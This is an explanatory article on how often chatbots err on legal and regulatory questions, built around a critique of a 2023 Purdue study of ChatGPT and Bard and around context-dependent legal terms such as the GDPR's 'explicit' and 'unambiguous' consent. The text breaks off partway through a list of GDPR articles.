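# Error rates of language models on legal and regulatory questions, and the role of context-dependent legal terms

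## Language models as a source of answers about the law

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. People ask these chatbots many legal questions about their tenancies, jobs, purchases, visas and businesses. The answers usually read well, but some are wrong. Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to measure how often this happens and explain why.

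### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. These probabilities come from training, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge collection of text well, then trains it further on examples of helpful answers. This procedure does not include looking up statutes. When a model recites a rule correctly from memory, it can do so because the rule, or descriptions of it, appeared often enough in the training text.

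The definition of consent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, includes the words "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Web pages about privacy sometimes replace "unambiguous" with "explicit", which is the name of a stricter standard. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and ..." and gives "unambiguous" a probability of 90% and "explicit" 10% (the numbers are invented). If the chatbot picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about one run in ten will contain the wrong word. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days, and a single run is weak evidence of how reliable a model is. A developer can make the program always take the most likely token, which removes most of the variation but doesn't help when that token is wrong.

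A model's training text also stops at a cut-off date and mixes the laws of many countries. Ryan and Hardie, in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, put the same six questions on family, employment, consumer and housing law to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard. Some answers described fault-based divorce, which England and Wales abolished in April 2022. The first answers were often based on American law, frequently with no indication of this, and for most of the questions the testers had to ask whether any English law covered the problem. Those four systems are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. Both causes of error remain, because every model has a cut-off and nearly every model learns from more than one legal system.

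Many current chatbots use retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to rely less on memory. Software searches the web or a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. If a tenant in England asks how long a landlord has to protect a deposit, the search can bring up section 213 of the Housing Act 2004, and the model can take the 30-day limit from the Act. This works when the search finds the right passage, from the right country, in the version now in force.

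A hallucination is a statement by a model that the law or the supplied sources do not support. The best-known kind in law is the invented case. Ryan and Hardie mention a civil case in Manchester in which a person without a lawyer reportedly cited fictitious judgments and said they came from ChatGPT. Other hallucinations are harder to catch. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, describes how a client might look up a case, find it on a court's website and feel reassured, although the judge never said what the chatbot claimed. Davies is a criminal defence lawyer in Kansas and was writing from practice, so the example does not show how often this happens.

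A false premise is a wrong assumption built into a question. For example, someone might ask which article of the GDPR requires a company to get consent before it uses any personal data. No article does, because consent is only one of the six legal grounds listed in Article 6, so a correct answer has to start by correcting the question. A chatbot that names an article has built its answer on the false premise. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a paper about people who go to court without a lawyer, Lou and Shin (2026) call this the most concerning outcome for such users and probably the most likely one.

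### Three kinds of legal question

A legal question is about what the law requires, allows or provides. A regulatory question is a legal question about the rules for a particular activity, usually rules that a public authority enforces. Examples include how a shop may use its customers' email addresses and what a food label must list.

Some legal questions are only about what a rule says. Anyone can check the answer to "How long does a landlord have to protect a deposit?" against the statute. Other questions are about what a word in a rule means, such as what counts as "explicit" consent. The answer may depend on something outside the rule's text, such as a definition elsewhere in the same law, court decisions or a regulator's guidance. Many questions are about how a rule applies to someone's facts. Davies gives the example of a business owner who wants to know whether a late shipment lets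 her cancel a supply contract. A chatbot might find the right paragraph of the contract and summarise it accurately. But the advice could change if she agreed by email to wait another week, and she may not think to mention the email.

People who ask chatbots about the law mostly ask about their own situations. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) studied 2,122 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. An AI model labelled the conversations, and two reviewers checked 200 of them. Of the 1,367 with legal content, 52.1% mainly sought advice on the user's rights and options ("Can my landlord evict me for this?"), 21.4% mainly sought information or an explanation, and 13.2% mainly asked how to carry out a procedure such as filing an appeal. Only 1.4% mainly sought a review of an existing document, the category that includes asking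 what a clause means. The researchers deliberately over-represented legal conversations in the sample, so these figures describe the mix of legal requests within it, not how common legal questions are in chatbot use generally.

Questions about the meaning of a word look rare in those numbers, partly because the categories sort requests by what the user wants from them. A person who asks about eviction does not ask what "tenant" means, but the answer may depend on whether they are legally a tenant or a lodger. A model can therefore get a legal term wrong even when the question never contains it, so any count of errors about words has to examine the answers as well as the questions.

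### Who asks, and how often

TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier.

According to Clio's *Legal Trends Report* (2026), 24% of US adults have already used AI to answer a legal question, a figure Davies reports in *Newsweek* as nearly one in four. Another 40% would consider it, and 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software to law firms, including an AI product, and has a commercial interest in the idea that clients are moving to AI. Its web page for the report presents these numbers alongside the claim that firms using its AI product earn 8.1% more revenue per responsible lawyer than comparable firms. The page gives no sample size or survey dates. The 24% may well be right, but it deserves less weight than a figure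 with a published method.

*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the legal charity JUSTICE, describes a British survey that the charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, between December 2025 and January 2026. The survey covered 3,287 people, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of that group (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

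The British figure is lower than Clio's partly because JUSTICE counted only help with an actual dispute within two years, whereas Clio's 24% covers any legal question at any time. Surveys that measure willingness to use AI, rather than actual use, report higher figures still. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports that 39% of 2,000 people surveyed for the comparison website Uswitch would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor.

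Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey relied on a chatbot alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people with a dispute, but they were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of a large sample of conversations with the company's chatbot, found that about 6% of them sought personal guidance, in nine areas including law. Some users told the chatbot they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

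Seventy-seven respondents to the JUSTICE survey also shared their conversations. Several had asked for answers without legal jargon, and one had pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". These requests are sensible, but the plainer version can lose meaning, because "explicit" and "unambiguous" both become "clear".

All four systems that Ryan and Hardie tested recommended getting professional help. But *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tracked popular chatbots with downloadable models and found that they increasingly perform tasks that courts have reserved for lawyers and less often recommend consulting one.

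### What a wrong answer can cost

In the Uswitch survey, nearly a quarter of people who had taken advice from AI said some of it was wrong and caused a real problem. The figure covers advice on all subjects, including health and relationships, so it is not an error rate for legal advice.

JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026) includes a question from a person who bought an electric car in March and saw it fail in early August: "What are my rights?" Suppose the seller was a dealer, and a chatbot replies only that a buyer in the UK has 30 days to reject faulty goods. The buyer, several months too late, pays for the repair. The reply is true, but it leaves out the buyer's other rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The buyer can require the dealer to repair or replace the car and, if one attempt fails, can claim a price reduction or hand the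 car back. Because the fault appeared within six months of delivery, the law also presumes that it was there from the start unless the dealer proves otherwise. Ryan and Hardie found similar omissions in their test, where some answers left out really important parts of the law.

Losses like this are hard to detect, because a person who never learns of a claim does not bring one. AI may often discourage people from seeking redress. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports Legal Ombudsman research in which AI was more likely to discourage dissatisfied law firm clients from complaining than to encourage them. Some of those complaints may have been hopeless and the advice sound, but the client usually has no way of telling. Lou and Shin make the same point about people in court without a lawyer, arguing that the users whose questions are most likely to produce errors are also the least able to spot them.

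In the other case, a nutrition coach who runs a small business in Dublin wants an online form to ask new clients about illnesses and medication, and asks a chatbot what sort of consent the GDPR requires. The answer describes the ordinary standard, under which a clear affirmative action is enough. The coach therefore adds a note that the answers will help in planning a diet, and treats a completed form as agreement. But a business that relies on consent to use health data needs explicit consent, meaning an express statement of agreement, and the form doesn't ask for one. The fault goes unnoticed until a client complains, and by then it affects every client on file. The coach may have to go back to each of them, stop using the data and answer to the regulator.

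Small firms often face such questions without a lawyer. In a survey of more than 10,000 of them, the Legal Services Board's *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses* found that 32% had a legal issue in a year and only a quarter used professional help in response. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT to plan, start, run or grow a business in March 2026. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* warns that people who use AI for legal problems may lack both the protections they expect and a clear route to complain.

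### Two claims about the errors

A 2023 study of two chatbots' security and privacy advice used the coach's mistake as the example to explain its results. The study claims that models get a larger share of answers wrong on legal and regulatory questions than on other subjects. It attributes these errors to models missing the context-dependent meanings of legal terms. Law is full of terms of art, which are words with a settled technical meaning that can differ from the everyday one. For some of these terms, the correct meaning changes with the statute, provision, contract or legal system in which the word appears.

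Language models might do worst on law for reasons unrelated to misunderstanding legal terms. They might repeat repealed statutes, answer from the wrong country's rules or lack a fact that the user left out. A model could also confuse "explicit" with "unambiguous" every time and still make fewer mistakes on law than on medicine. Checking whether law is the worst subject requires a fair comparison between subjects, while checking whether the terms are to blame requires changing the legal term and keeping the rest of the question the same.

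## The 2023 study that found the highest error rates in law and regulation

The 2023 study tested chatbots' advice about computer security and online privacy, and law was a small part of it. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) examined whether ChatGPT and Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, would correct common misconceptions. One was the belief that a website is trustworthy because it uses HTTPS, the encrypted connection behind a browser's padlock symbol. The team, three computer scientists at Purdue University, collected the answers on 14 and 15 March 2023, so the error rates don't show how often current chatbots make mistakes. The differences in error rates between topics may persist in newer chatbots, and the team's explanation for them may still apply.

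### The 122 claims

To find the misconceptions, the team ran 56 Google Scholar searches, each pairing one of 14 topics with a phrase such as "mental model" or "user perception". These returned about 400 academic works. The team extracted more than 500 misconceptions from the relevant ones and had 122 left after removing duplicates. All but one came from works published between 2014 and 2023.

| Category | Claims | Example of a false claim |
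|---|---|---|
| Crypto and blockchain | 25 | Every blockchain transaction is anonymous |
| Privacy and anonymity tools | 25 | Employers can't track staff who browse in private mode |
| Malware and device security | 21 | A website can't harm my PC unless I download something |
| Web security and privacy | 20 | Websites that use HTTPS are trustworthy |
| Connected devices | 17 | In a smart home, only the devices I actively use collect data about me |
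| Law and regulation | 14 | Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must be explicit |

Law is the smallest category. Chen and colleagues put the full list of claims in an online data package and quote five about the GDPR in the paper. One is the claim about explicit consent. The other four are that people have an absolute right to be forgotten, that collecting children's data always requires parental consent, that every business will have to follow the new data portability rules (which let people take their data to another service), and that the GDPR treats pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, exactly like other personal data.

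All five match headings, almost word for word, in *The general data protection regulation*, an article by two data protection lawyers, Lee and Pickering (2016). It lists 15 myths about the GDPR and explains what is wrong with each, so many of the 14 law claims probably came from it. If so, the law category is unusual, because the Purdue team meant to collect beliefs held by the general public. Lee and Pickering were writing in a professional journal, and some of their myths would never occur to most people, such as the myth that a company no longer needs a contract with the firms that process data on its behalf. Such claims require more specialised knowledge than the claim about HTTPS, and a chatbot could do worse on them for that reason alone.

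The category's boundary is also unclear. Another claim in the study is that the government would need a warrant to see what someone did in a browser's private mode. This is a legal claim, but it reads like a finding from research on private browsing, and the team may well have classified it under privacy tools.

### How the team asked and how it marked the answers

Every question had the same form: "I've heard of this claim: ... Is it true?" The team chose this wording to imitate an ordinary user who knows no tricks for getting better answers. To test ChatGPT, the team sent the questions to gpt-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API, with the default settings. The team had no API access to Bard, so it typed the questions into Bard's website and deleted the history after each one to keep one answer from influencing the next.

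Two of the authors then read the answers and gave each one a label:

- **Negate:** the answer points out that the claim is false.
- **Support:** the answer affirms the claim.
- **Partially support:** the answer affirms the claim to a limited degree and doesn't mention what is wrong with it.
- **Noncommittal:** the answer takes no position.
- **Unrelated:** the answer misses the point of the question.

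Every claim on the list was supposed to be false, so "negate" was always the correct label. A chatbot that denied every claim would have had a perfect score. The two readers worked separately before comparing results, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

About 3% of ChatGPT's answers and 1% of Bard's opened by saying that the claim was true and then refuted it. When asked about the absolute right to be forgotten, for instance, ChatGPT began with "Yes, it is true" and then explained that the right is not absolute. The team labelled such answers "negate" because it judged the whole text. That is a fair way to label them, but a hurried reader would have come away thinking the claim was true.

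### One question per claim

In the first experiment, the team asked each chatbot about each claim once. ChatGPT supported 20 of the 122 false claims, an error rate of 16.4%, and Bard supported 32, or 26.2%. The average, 21.3%, is the figure in the paper's abstract. ChatGPT's lower error rate reflects more noncommittal answers, 12 to Bard's two, rather than better knowledge. ChatGPT refuted 86 claims and Bard refuted 88.

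ChatGPT did worst on law, where it supported six of the 14 claims (42.9%). It did best on malware, where it supported one of 21 claims, although it took no position on four others. Bard did worst on privacy tools, where it supported eight of 25 claims (32%). Chen and colleagues put Bard's error rate in law at around 25%, or three or four of the 14 claims. This experiment alone would suggest that law was a weak area for ChatGPT and about average for Bard.

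### Five answers per claim

The team then asked each question four more times and judged all five answers together. They counted the chatbot as correct on a claim only if it refuted the claim all five times, and as wrong if it supported the claim even once. In the slides for their conference talk, Chen and colleagues give the example of a claim that virtual private networks (VPNs) keep hackers out of a device. The chatbot refuted the claim three times and supported it twice, so the team counted this as an error.

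This rule turns a modest chance of error into a large one. If a chatbot has a 10% chance of supporting a certain false claim each time someone asks, and the runs are independent, its chance of making no mistakes in five runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its chance of making at least one is 41%. In general, if the chance of error per answer is p, the chance of at least one error in five answers is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This is 23% when p is 5% and 67% when p is 20%.

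A strict rule can be reasonable, because if thousands of people ask a chatbot the same question, some of them will get the bad answer, and the team wanted to capture that. But the rule measures the share of claims that went wrong at least once, not the share of answers that were wrong. The error rate also couldn't fall below the first experiment's, because the five answers included the one from that experiment, and a claim that was already an error stayed an error whatever the chatbot said afterwards.

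| Test | ChatGPT: errors | Bard: errors | ChatGPT: correct | Bard: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 20 (16.4%) | 32 (26.2%) | 86 (70.5%) | 88 (72.1%) |
| Same question five times | 33 (27.0%) | 37 (30.3%) | 71 (58.2%) | 78 (63.9%) |
| Original question and four paraphrases | 41 (33.6%) | 48 (39.3%) | 56 (45.9%) | 58 (47.5%) |

*Number and share of the 122 claims. The remaining claims were neither correct nor errors, for example because one of the answers was noncommittal.*

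The rise from 16.4% to 27.0% is much smaller than independent runs would produce. If ChatGPT had had a 16.4% chance of error on every claim in each run, it would have got about 59% of the claims wrong at least once in five runs, more than twice the actual figure. Instead, it repeatedly got certain claims wrong and was fairly reliable on most of the others. Bard was more consistent, giving 85.2% of claims the same label every time, compared with 70.5% for ChatGPT. Four more rounds of questions added only five claims to the ones Bard got wrong.

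In this experiment, both chatbots had their highest error rates in law, at 50% for ChatGPT and 42.9% for Bard. Their lowest were in connected devices, at 17.7% and 11.8%, and both had an error rate of 23.8% on malware. For ChatGPT, though, law stood out less than it had after one question. The four extra rounds raised its law errors from six to seven, while its errors in the other five categories rose from 14 to 26. The ratio of its error rate in law to its rate in the other categories fell from more than three to about two. For Bard, law stood out more, because two or three of the five claims it newly got wrong were about law. This was enough to raise its error rate in law from an ordinary level to the highest of any category.

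### Paraphrased questions

The third experiment varied the wording of each claim, since people phrase the same question differently. The team tested 27 paraphrasing services and 10 downloadable models, kept the two that best preserved meaning, and selected four good paraphrases of each claim by hand. It gave each chatbot each paraphrase once and judged the four answers together with the answer to the original wording, again counting a single "support" as an error.

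This test and the one that repeated the original question both used five answers per claim, so their results can be compared fairly. Rewording the question led ChatGPT to make errors on eight more claims than repeating it did, and Bard on 11 more. Bard also gave answers with different labels on 44.3% of the claims when the question was reworded, compared with 14.8% when it was repeated. Law and web security had the highest error rates.

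The two chatbots' average error rate in this test was 36.5%. A summary by Arunasalam (2024), which has the same title as the paper, *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, gives 30.95%, which doesn't match the paper's table. The 32.6% in the paper's abstract is the average over both chatbots and both five-answer tests. The abstract presents this as an increase from 21.3%, but part of the increase comes from judging five answers instead of one.

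Some of the paraphrases also shifted the meaning slightly. The original claim about pseudonymised data contains the word "exactly", which all four paraphrases omit. Lee and Pickering call even the original only "WRONG(ISH)", because data protection rules do apply to pseudonymised data, with some relaxations. The claim is closer to true without "exactly", so a chatbot that agreed with it made a smaller mistake than the label suggests.

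### The source check

In the last experiment, the team followed up its repeated questions by asking, "Can you provide the URLs of your source?" ChatGPT supplied 946 links for 108 of the claims. Bard always refused, but its original answers sometimes came with a list of sources, from which the team collected 66 links covering 29 claims.

A link counted as valid if the page was online or if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy. Only 32.3% of ChatGPT's links were valid, compared with 78.8% of Bard's. This version of ChatGPT had no access to the web, so it could only produce addresses by predicting likely text. Bard could search the web, so its 21.2% of invalid links is more surprising. But only 55.8% of Bard's valid links led to a page on the subject of the claim, compared with 81.7% of ChatGPT's.

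The team then checked whether bad sources were responsible for the wrong answers that came with valid links. It read all 20 of the linked pages for Bard and a third of those for ChatGPT.

| What the page contained | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Only general information on the subject | 35% | 54.8% |
| False information | 10% | 9.5% |
| The correct answer | 25% | 23.8% |
| Nothing on the subject of the claim | 30% | 11.9% |

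Two of the examples are about law. ChatGPT agreed that collecting children's data always requires parental consent and linked to a page on the legal requirements for children's gaming apps. Arunasalam explains that the page ignores cases in which parental consent is not necessary, so the error was already on the web, where a model could learn it. Bard agreed that every business would have to follow the data portability rules and linked to a copy of Article 20 of the GDPR, which sets out those rules. According to Lee and Pickering, Article 20 applies only when a business processes data on the basis of consent or a contract, so the text Bard linked to contradicts its answer.

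Chen and colleagues treat cases like this as failures to take in the whole source. That is plausible for Bard, although a link next to an answer doesn't prove that the answer came from the page. It can't be right for ChatGPT. ChatGPT agreed that bookmarks saved in private browsing disappear afterwards, then linked to a Mozilla help page which states that they remain. It had no way of opening the page, so it produced both the wrong answer and the working address from memory.

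Bard's links covered only 29 claims across all subjects, so the source check can have included no more than a few of the 14 law claims. The two examples show how particular errors could have happened, but they can't explain why the error rate was higher in law than in other subjects.

### How much 14 claims can show

The law category has 14 claims, so each one changes the error rate by 7.1 percentage points. With two fewer errors on law claims in the repeated test, Bard's error rate in law would have been 28.6%, slightly below its average for all subjects. As the smallest category, law is also the most likely to rank highest or lowest by chance.

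ChatGPT got six of 14 law claims wrong, so the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate on claims of this kind is about 21% to 67% (by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples). For the other five categories combined, where it got 14 of 108 claims wrong, the interval is about 8% to 21%.

ChatGPT made 20 errors on the 122 claims in the first experiment. If those errors had fallen at random, between two and three of them would have landed on the 14 law claims on average. By Fisher's exact test, six or more would have done so only about 1.2% of the time. Taken alone, that is fairly strong evidence that law was harder for ChatGPT. But nobody had picked out law in advance, and the team would have reported whichever of the six categories had the highest error rate. The simplest correction is to multiply by six, which gives about 7%, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical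 significance.

The repeated test gives weaker evidence, even though its error rates are higher. ChatGPT made seven errors in 14, against 26 in 108, and the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is about 4.6% before the correction and 28% after it. For Bard, which made six errors in 14, against 31 in 108, the probability is about 22% even before the correction.

Both chatbots did worst on law in the repeated test, but they were answering the same 14 questions, so their agreement suggests that these particular claims were difficult. It doesn't establish that legal claims in general are difficult, especially if most of the 14 came from a single list of 15 myths about one regulation, which would be a narrow sample of the law.

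ChatGPT probably had more trouble with these law claims than with the rest, though the size of the difference can't be determined. The evidence that Bard did too is weak. These results are a good reason to run a larger test, but they do not establish that language models are worst at law.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a test of newer models on the same 122 claims. The closest successor, *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), cites the Purdue study but uses real questions from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. Kim, Wu and colleagues put 270 requests for security or privacy advice to five models, ten times each, and had three AI models score the answers from 1 to 10 against a checklist. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7, meaning "good but improvable", on 98% of the requests, compared with 94% for Gemini 3.1, 91% for Claude 4.7 and 47%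 for Llama 4, a model with downloadable weights.

These figures can't be converted into Purdue error rates. Kim and colleagues averaged the ten answers, so one bad answer among nine good ones would barely change the score, whereas under the Purdue rule that one answer would have made the whole claim count as an error. The commercial models they tested could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do in March 2023, and none of their nine categories is law.

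In one request that does come close to a Purdue claim, a user assumed that a site with HTTPS must be safe. Claude 4.7 rejected the idea in both of the answers that Kim and colleagues compare. According to one answer, HTTPS guarantees encryption and confirms which domain the user has reached, while according to the other, it guarantees only encryption. Both scored at least 9. Newer models are evidently much better at this sort of question, but this line of research provides no comparable evidence for the legal claims.

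### The explanation the team offered

Chen and colleagues suggest that error rates were higher in law because "the language used may require more context". Their example is the claim that consent under the GDPR must be explicit. They write that a user might ask about this claim knowing how privacy law uses "explicit", while the chatbots confused the word with "unambiguous". The slides give only one line of explanation, about the "legal context of word".

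They offer this as a conjecture ("We posit"), and their experiments did not test it. For future work, they propose rewriting the legal claims in plain language and asking again. They could not have settled the question from the labels either, because the labels record only whether an answer supported a claim, not why.

The other claims quoted in the study fit the explanation poorly. Four of the five are false because of an everyday word. These are the claims that the right to be forgotten is "absolute", that parental consent is "always" necessary, that portability applies to "every" business, and that the GDPR treats pseudonymised data "exactly" like other data. Each overstates a real rule. ChatGPT agreed with the claim about parental consent, and Bard with the one about portability, but either error could have come from missing the exceptions to a rule rather than misunderstanding a legal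 term.

The claim about consent can be read the same way. As Lee and Pickering point out, the GDPR requires explicit consent for sensitive data, and the false claim extends this requirement to all personal data. A chatbot may agree with the claim because it treats "explicit" and "unambiguous" as synonyms, or because it distinguishes the two terms correctly but misidentifies which standard applies to which data.

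## Legal terms that depend on context, and the difference between explicit and unambiguous consent

To tell whether a model has confused two words or is wrong about which standard applies, readers need to know how a legal term can depend on context and what EU law requires for "explicit" and "unambiguous" consent.

### How a legal term can depend on context

Many words in a statute mean the same thing in every context. *Polysemy and the Law* (Hemel, 2023) gives the example of a New York traffic law that caps the speed on a motorway at 65 miles per hour, where "mile" and "hour" have their everyday meanings. But a reader who gives a context-dependent term the wrong meaning can get the law wrong even if they understand every other word in the sentence.

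| Kind of term | Example | What a reader needs in order to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday word with a technical legal sense | "Trust" | Awareness that the word is a legal term here |
| Word with several legal senses | "Charge" | The area of law, usually clear from the sentence |
| Word that one document redefines | "Trademarks" in a contract | The definition, which may be many pages away |
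| Term whose effect changes between legal systems | "Liquidated damages" | The country whose law applies |
| Near-synonyms that set different standards | "Explicit" and "unambiguous" consent | What the law requires under each word, and which provision applies |

### Everyday words with a legal meaning

In everyday English, trust means confidence in someone, but in law a trust is an arrangement in which one person holds property for the benefit of another. If a man leaves his house to his brother "on trust for my daughter", the brother becomes the legal owner but has to use the house for the daughter's benefit. *Let's Tackle This Translation Task* (Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber, 2026), a study of how language models translate Italian legal texts into German, uses the word as an example.

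Linguists call a word with several related meanings polysemous. Hemel, a law professor at New York University, examines how far a word's legal meaning overlaps with its everyday one. Sometimes the legal meaning is narrower. A commercial fisherman called Yates told a crew member to throw undersized grouper back into the Gulf of Mexico, and prosecutors charged him under a statute against destroying a "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A fish is a tangible object in the everyday sense, but the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2015, and its lead opinion limited the phrase, in that statute, to objects that record or preserve information.

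In other cases the legal meaning is broader than the everyday one. In a section of the US tax code on charitable gifts, "church" includes synagogues and mosques. "Duty" in the law of negligence is both narrower and broader than the everyday word. American courts often hold that the police have no duty to protect a particular person from an attacker, although most people would say they do. But they may also find that a driver breached a duty by failing for a moment to see a mule in the road, which few people would call a moral failing.

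Someone who uses a term's everyday meaning will apply a rule too broadly if the legal meaning is narrower, and too narrowly if it is broader. They would convict the fisherman, whom the statute doesn't cover, and exclude the mosque from a tax rule that covers it.

Confusion is less likely when a term's legal and everyday meanings are far apart, as with "suit", which can mean a lawsuit or a set of clothes. It is also unlikely with terms that have no everyday meaning, such as "Roth IRA", an American retirement account. The risk is greater when the two meanings are similar but not identical. Hemel compares this to the "uncanny valley", where things are hard to grasp because they are almost the same. Obscure jargon may therefore cause fewer errors than familiar words. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) found that language models made more errors on redefined everyday words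 than on invented ones.

Lawmakers could avoid the problem by inventing words. Hemel imagines a negligence law under which courts decide whether the defendant had a "doodad", rather than a duty, towards the victim. Courts could give "doodad" exactly the meaning they wanted, but the public would learn nothing from the word, judges would get no help from it in hard cases, and it would have no moral weight. "Duty" informs the public, helps judges and has moral weight, but its legal meaning occasionally causes outrage. After a stabbing on the New York subway in 2011, the city argued, correctly under state law, that its police had no duty to protect the victim, and one man responded on public radio by asking why the city had police at all.

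### Words with several legal meanings

Some words have more than one legal meaning. Di Natale and colleagues give the example of "charge", which can mean the formal accusation against a defendant or a judge's instructions to a jury. In English property law it can also mean a lender's claim over a house. "Duty" can mean an element of negligence, a trustee's obligations or a tax on imports.

The surrounding sentence usually shows which meaning is correct. When a judge delivers a charge to the jury, for example, "charge" means instructions, not an accusation. A translator has to choose between the meanings, because the other language may have a separate word for each. The Italian term *procedura concorsuale* means insolvency proceedings in one area of law and a competitive examination in another. Di Natale and colleagues' test sentences all contain enough clues to settle the meaning, so this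 kind of term is relatively manageable for a person or model that reads the whole sentence.

### Words that a document redefines

A contract can give a common word a special meaning. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Suppose the distributor notices a rival selling goods under a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. The distributor should probably report it under the usual meaning of "trademark", but this clause doesn't require a report under the contract's definition.

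Only the capital letter in the reporting clause hints at this. The drafters didn't repeat the definitions there because they were writing for readers who had already seen them. A person who opens the contract at that page, or a chatbot whose search retrieves only that clause, can therefore give a wrong answer that is fully consistent with the clause's wording.

Statutes can also give ordinary words special meanings. The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" a protected animal and defines the word with a list that includes hunting, trapping and harming. In 1995 the Supreme Court accepted that this definition covers serious damage to a habitat that kills or injures wildlife. A landowner could therefore "take" an owl by cutting down trees, without touching the bird. Hemel notes that no English dictionary gives "take" this meaning.

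### Terms whose effect changes between legal systems

Liquidated damages are an amount that a contract fixes in advance as payment for a breach. Krallmann, in *When Legal Terminology is Correct But the Answer is Still Wrong*, compares them with the penalty clause of many civil-law countries, including France and Germany. A translation program will readily swap one term for the other. Krallmann notes that common-law courts enforce a liquidated damages clause only if the amount is a genuine estimate of the likely loss, whereas civil-law courts generally enforce a penalty that exceeds the loss, although a judge can sometimes adjust it.

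The article is sponsored content from a company that sells legal language data, and its account of the common-law test is out of date for England. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court moved away from asking whether the amount was a genuine estimate. English courts now ask whether it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Krallmann's general point still holds, and this change extends it by showing that the term's effect depends on the date as well as the country.

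Suppose a supplier agrees to pay €50,000 if a delivery is even a day late, and the delay would cost the buyer about €5,000. An English court might refuse to enforce the clause if the buyer had no interest that could justify so large a sum, and the buyer would then have to prove the actual loss. A French court would start by treating the clause as valid, but could reduce the amount if it was manifestly excessive. If a person asks a chatbot "Is this clause enforceable?" without naming a country, more than one answer could be correct.

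The same concept can also have different names in different countries. A collective agreement between employers and a union is called a *Tarifvertrag* in Germany, a *Kollektivvertrag* in Austria and a *Gesamtarbeitsvertrag* in Switzerland, and each country has its own rules on it.

### Near-synonyms that set different standards

Hemel compares the meanings of the same word in different settings and excludes pairs of different words, such as "duty" and "responsibility". Research on polysemy therefore doesn't cover every way legal language can mislead. Two words that are nearly interchangeable in conversation may have different legal consequences. For example, people who come home to a broken window and missing belongings often say they were robbed, but in English law this is burglary or theft, because robbery requires force or the threat of it.

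The GDPR sets different standards for "explicit" and "unambiguous" consent. Outside the law, both words describe something clear, and replacing "explicit agreement" with "unambiguous agreement" rarely changes a sentence much. A reader may therefore have a reasonable idea of each word and still fail to distinguish them. Lawyers generally presume that different words in related provisions of a statute have different meanings.

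### Ordinary consent: Article 4(11) and recital 32

Consent is one of the six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. Article 4(11) defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action".

This definition requires that the person have a real choice, that the request concern a particular purpose, and that the person know at least who will use the data and what for. "Unambiguous" also requires that there be no real doubt about whether the person agreed. According to *Consent, its modalities, dynamics and record-keeping* (Krog, 2017), a literal reading is that the statement or action must be open to only one interpretation.

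Recital 32, a paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, lists ways a person can consent, including ticking a box on a website, choosing technical settings, or other conduct that clearly indicates acceptance in the context. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. *Europe's big opportunity* (2015), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's adviser on privacy, explains that recitals have no independent legal force. Courts can still use them to interpret the articles.

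The European Data Protection Board (2020) gives the most detailed guidance in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*. The Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, so its guidelines are a good indication of what regulators will accept, although they don't bind the courts. The guidelines describe a clear affirmative act as a deliberate action to consent to the particular use of the data. A gesture such as swiping a bar on a screen or turning a phone in a figure of eight can be enough, as long as the person has clear information about what it means.

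### Explicit consent: Articles 9, 22 and 49

The GDPR requires explicit consent in three situations where a business relies on consent and the risk to the person is higher:

- **Sensitive data, Article 9(2)(a).** The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life and a few other subjects. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions.
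- **Automated decisions, Article 22(2)(c).** People have a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a computer if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A business may make such a decision with the person's explicit consent.
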